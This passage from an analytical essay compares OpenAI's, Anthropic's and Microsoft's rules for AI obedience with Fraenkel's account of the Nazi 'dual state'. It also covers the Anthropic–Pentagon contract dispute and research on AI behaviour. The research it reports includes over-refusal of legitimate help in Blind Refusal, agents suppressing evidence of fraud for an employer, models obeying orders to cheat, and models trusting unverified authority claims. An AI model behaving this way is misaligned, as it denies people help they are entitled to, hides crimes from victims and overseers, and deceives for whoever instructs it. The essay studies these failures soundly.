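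Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules (OpenAI, 2025), the model was to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into "specific categories" that called for a refusal or a limited, safe answer. The content of an instruction mattered mainly in these exceptions. A list like this offers what Radbruch called legal certainty. The same version included persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never assist.

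A model would probably not recognise persecution in a single file. The driving licence case of 1937 concerned only one applicant. Anyone who saw all such refusals together could have recognised a policy against the regime's opponents, but an AI that processes applications one at a time would not see them together unless somebody built it to.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganized it around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company also dropped most of its rules on style. The greater role of judgement matters more when a model receives an abusive order. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't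 address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

Faithfulness to intent does not help much when the intent is harmful. The registrar who withheld the certificate did exactly what the Gestapo wanted. Minimizing harm, another of the five values, would count against withholding it, and the model's choice would depend on how it weighed the two.

A new section on oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to remain correctable. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should make errors and risks visible and should not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. These duties limit what the model may do to its overseers, whatever it thinks of their orders. They do not require it to check an order's source or content, though the duty to make risks visible could lead it to report a suspicious pattern.

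Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that several reasons support the same answer in many of the new examples, so they teach little about hard cases. This weakness matters for a properly authorized order with a harmful purpose, where the authority is a reason to comply and the harm is a reason to refuse. Examples in which these considerations agree don't teach a model how to choose between them. Cornelißen also notes OpenAI's concession that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

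### Microsoft's draft

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the company ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

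A model that fails a task rather than break a rule could be an obstacle to an official who wants a rule broken, much as Oegg of the Reich Labour Court was. But it would be useful to an official who can change the rules. Human control could likewise restrain arbitrary power or serve it, since those in control could be a body like the Gestapo.

The table shows what the main provisions would do with an abusive order that came from the right people in the right form.

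| Provision | Kind of test | Likely effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: official processes have the final say on oversight | Pedigree | Claude can refuse the task but cannot resist correction for refusing |
| Anthropic: stop helping if someone has taken over the chain of authority | Pedigree | None, because the chain is genuine |
| Anthropic: stop helping in case of extreme misconduct | Content | Stops the order if the misconduct is extreme and Claude can see it |
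| Anthropic: process, accountability and transparency | Neither, since it examines the power behind the order | Could stop it, if Claude recognises a question of power |
| OpenAI: authority by type of message | Pedigree | None, because the order has the rank it needs |
| OpenAI: rules that users and developers cannot override | Content | Stops the order only if a rule covers it |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: accept correction and shutdown | Neither | None |

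Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both add checks on content to the simple rule of obeying any authorized instruction. These checks work best against catastrophes and well-known crimes, whereas most of Fraenkel's cases concerned a licence, a job or a child's custody.

### Who authorized the authors?

An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" for the document it wrote for Claude. A political constitution limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled. Anthropic wrote its constitution for Claude rather than for the public, and calls it the "final authority" on how Claude should be and behave. On this view, the company uses the prestige of constitutional law without accepting any of its limits.

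Another, more sympathetic article in Lawfare notes that the document resembles a traditional constitution in setting out general values that override other instructions, including Anthropic's own policies. This constrains an Anthropic employee who writes a more specific guideline much more than it constrains the company, which can rewrite the constitution. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* therefore begins with how and when Anthropic will amend it. He also describes the two main complaints about the document, which are that the exercise is absurd and unnecessary and that it does not go nearly far enough.

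A text that a company can change at will comes with no legal guarantee, a problem Fraenkel would have recognised. The rules by which Best wanted the Nazi state to bind itself had no such guarantee either. But Anthropic is subject to courts and legislatures that it does not control. Anyone can also compare its conduct with the published text, which was impossible with the Gestapo because its instructions were unpublished.

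If a government took over writing these documents, it could supply the democratic mandate that developers lack, but as the most powerful user of AI, it would then also decide when AI should refuse.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

That possibility was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions.

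The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But it would not accept a company dictating how it made operational decisions. This is a serious argument, because voters can replace a government and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander cannot depend on a supplier's opinion of each operation.

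Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that officials can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and that AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, across the whole population. To the extent that this was legal, he thought the law had not caught up with the technology. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current AI was not reliable enough to control them. Amodei was therefore asking for a limit on some things the law might allow.

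The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures because she thought the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different statute. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defence contracts that spring but could work with other agencies while the cases continued.

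OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day Trump issued his order. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes and refers to particular laws and policies. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. One worry is that the department could loosen these limits by changing its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract fixes the standards as they stood when it was signed. That protects less well against new interpretations of existing policy than against new policies.

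### What "lawful" settles

A requirement that use be "lawful" works as a content test, a test of what the user does with the system, only if someone other than the user can decide what the law allows. In a secret military programme, the department's own lawyers decide first, and the people affected may never find out, in which case they cannot sue. The office that wants to use the model would also be the one assuring it that the use is lawful, and checking that assurance would mean checking who gave it.

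American officials have been wrong before about whether a government programme was lawful. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a provision of the Patriot Act, with the approval of a special court that met in secret. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. In 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held that the statute had never authorized it. If an AI had asked officials in 2010 whether the programme was lawful, they would have sincerely said yes and could have cited a judge's order.

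This is still very different from Germany in 1936. A public court eventually ruled against the government, and Congress then ended the bulk collection. In the 2026 dispute, a judge examined the government's claim that it was acting for national security and rejected it within weeks. But the lawsuits were about how the government had treated a company. They did not decide whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought, and nobody whose records might be in that data was a party.

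Anthropic's exceptions are weak because a company can add, drop or reinterpret its terms of use without a hearing, and a customer who disagrees can only turn to another company. The exceptions were a check on the department, which is useful where other checks are slow, but they were not law. A statute on purchased data would provide the same check with more legitimacy.

### Do models keep to the hierarchy?

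Researchers have tested whether models follow the simplest part of developers' rules, the ranking of instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3.5 on examples in which a lower-ranking message contradicted a higher-ranking one. The training improved the model's resistance to some attacks by up to 63%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

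In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues gave six models ordinary writing tasks with two formatting instructions that could not both be satisfied, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. One instruction was in the system message, which a developer writes, and the other was in the user's message. The models handled such instructions well when there was no conflict, but when the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system message in only about 10% to 46% of cases, depending on the model.

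The researchers then attributed the conflicting instructions to people with different levels of authority or expertise, or to a majority and a minority. These descriptions influenced the models more than the official message roles did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from their training text, and that later training on message roles does not fully override them.

Anyone can type that an instruction comes from the chief executive. A model that gives weight to such a claim is applying a pedigree test, which judges an instruction by its source, without verifying the source. By contrast, the Berlin labour court that enforced Hitler's unpublished order knew that he had signed it.

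The 2025 results are a poor guide to the best current systems, because models have improved since then. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions while an automated attacker kept generating new conflicts. The model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Ignoring a format instruction is also a mild form of disobedience, and a model that answers in the wrong language might still refuse to leak a password.

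Better scores on these tests would not help against the abuses Fraenkel described. The higher-ranking message is always the right one to follow in these experiments, so the registrar would score 100%, as would a model that applied the pedigree test perfectly.

### Would models help someone evade an unjust rule?

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models help people get around rules that do not deserve obedience. They wrote requests involving 19 kinds of authority. Some of the rules came from an illegitimate authority, while others were deeply unjust, absurd, or open to a justified exception. They gave the requests to 18 model versions from 7 families, and another model judged whether each answer helped and whether it recognised what was wrong with the rule.

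The models declined to help in 75.4% of 14,650 responses, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience. They could often identify a bad rule, but this did not change whether they helped, so a lack of moral understanding does not explain most of the refusals.

Fraenkel's client with the magazine photograph would probably have had trouble getting help from such a system. Without context, his plan to hide the photograph and plead guilty reads as a request for help misleading a court. A cautious model would have advised him to tell the truth, and following that advice might well have sent him to a camp.

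The result is limited because the researchers invented the cases and so knew that each rule was bad. A real system would have only the user's word, and some caution is reasonable because people who want to evade a good rule also call it unjust. But refusing is not neutral. If officials could use AI to enforce a rule while the people subject to it could not use AI to resist it, the technology would favour whoever was in charge.

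### Would an agent hide wrongdoing for its employer?

Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 recent models as agents in a simulated company. The agents came across evidence of fraud and violent crime, and suppressing it served the company's profits. Most of the models chose to suppress it. Some consistently resisted, so such systems do not inevitably behave this way. The researchers designed this single scenario to provoke the failure, so it cannot show how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office. It does show that, for many models, serving an employer can outweigh a very serious harm, in a case where nearly any content test would have ruled out suppressing the evidence.

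Human officials destroy evidence too, as the German justice ministry did when it had its files on prisoner transfers pulped. It is more useful to ask whether machines obey such orders more readily than people do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares people and language models in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants could earn more by lying about die rolls, because higher reported rolls paid more. Some gave written instructions to another person to do the reporting, and others gave them to a language model.

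When told to cheat fully, the language models were far more likely to comply than the human agents. Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Warnings that named and forbade the specific form of cheating worked best, and general appeals to ethics were less effective. These results support O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that replacing officials with AI would remove people who might have refused. However, the stakes were small sums of money, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

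In another experiment in the same study, participants either reported die rolls themselves or set a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they only chose the goal, because they could get the machine to cheat without telling it to. Hitler's complaint to Thierack about criminals in prison worked in much the same way. Checking each instruction for abusive content would miss both cases, since a goal such as "maximize profit" is not abusive in itself.

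None of these experiments reproduces a dual state. The instruction hierarchy tests involve conflicting orders but no injustice. *Blind Refusal* includes unjust rules, but no official uses AI to apply them. The company in Rivasseau and Fung's scenario is plainly committing crimes, whereas an abusive order in a dual state comes from the same authority as the proper ones and looks just like them.

Researchers could build such a test from Fraenkel's own material. They could put a model in charge of a registry and give it the statute on birth certificates, the rule that courts supervise registrars, and several hundred routine applications. Occasionally, the state police would send a correctly signed message forbidding one certificate without giving a reason. A court would overrule the police, who would comply in some runs and ignore the court in others. The researchers could then see whether the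 model treated the next police message differently in the two kinds of run, and how many certificates it had withheld by then.
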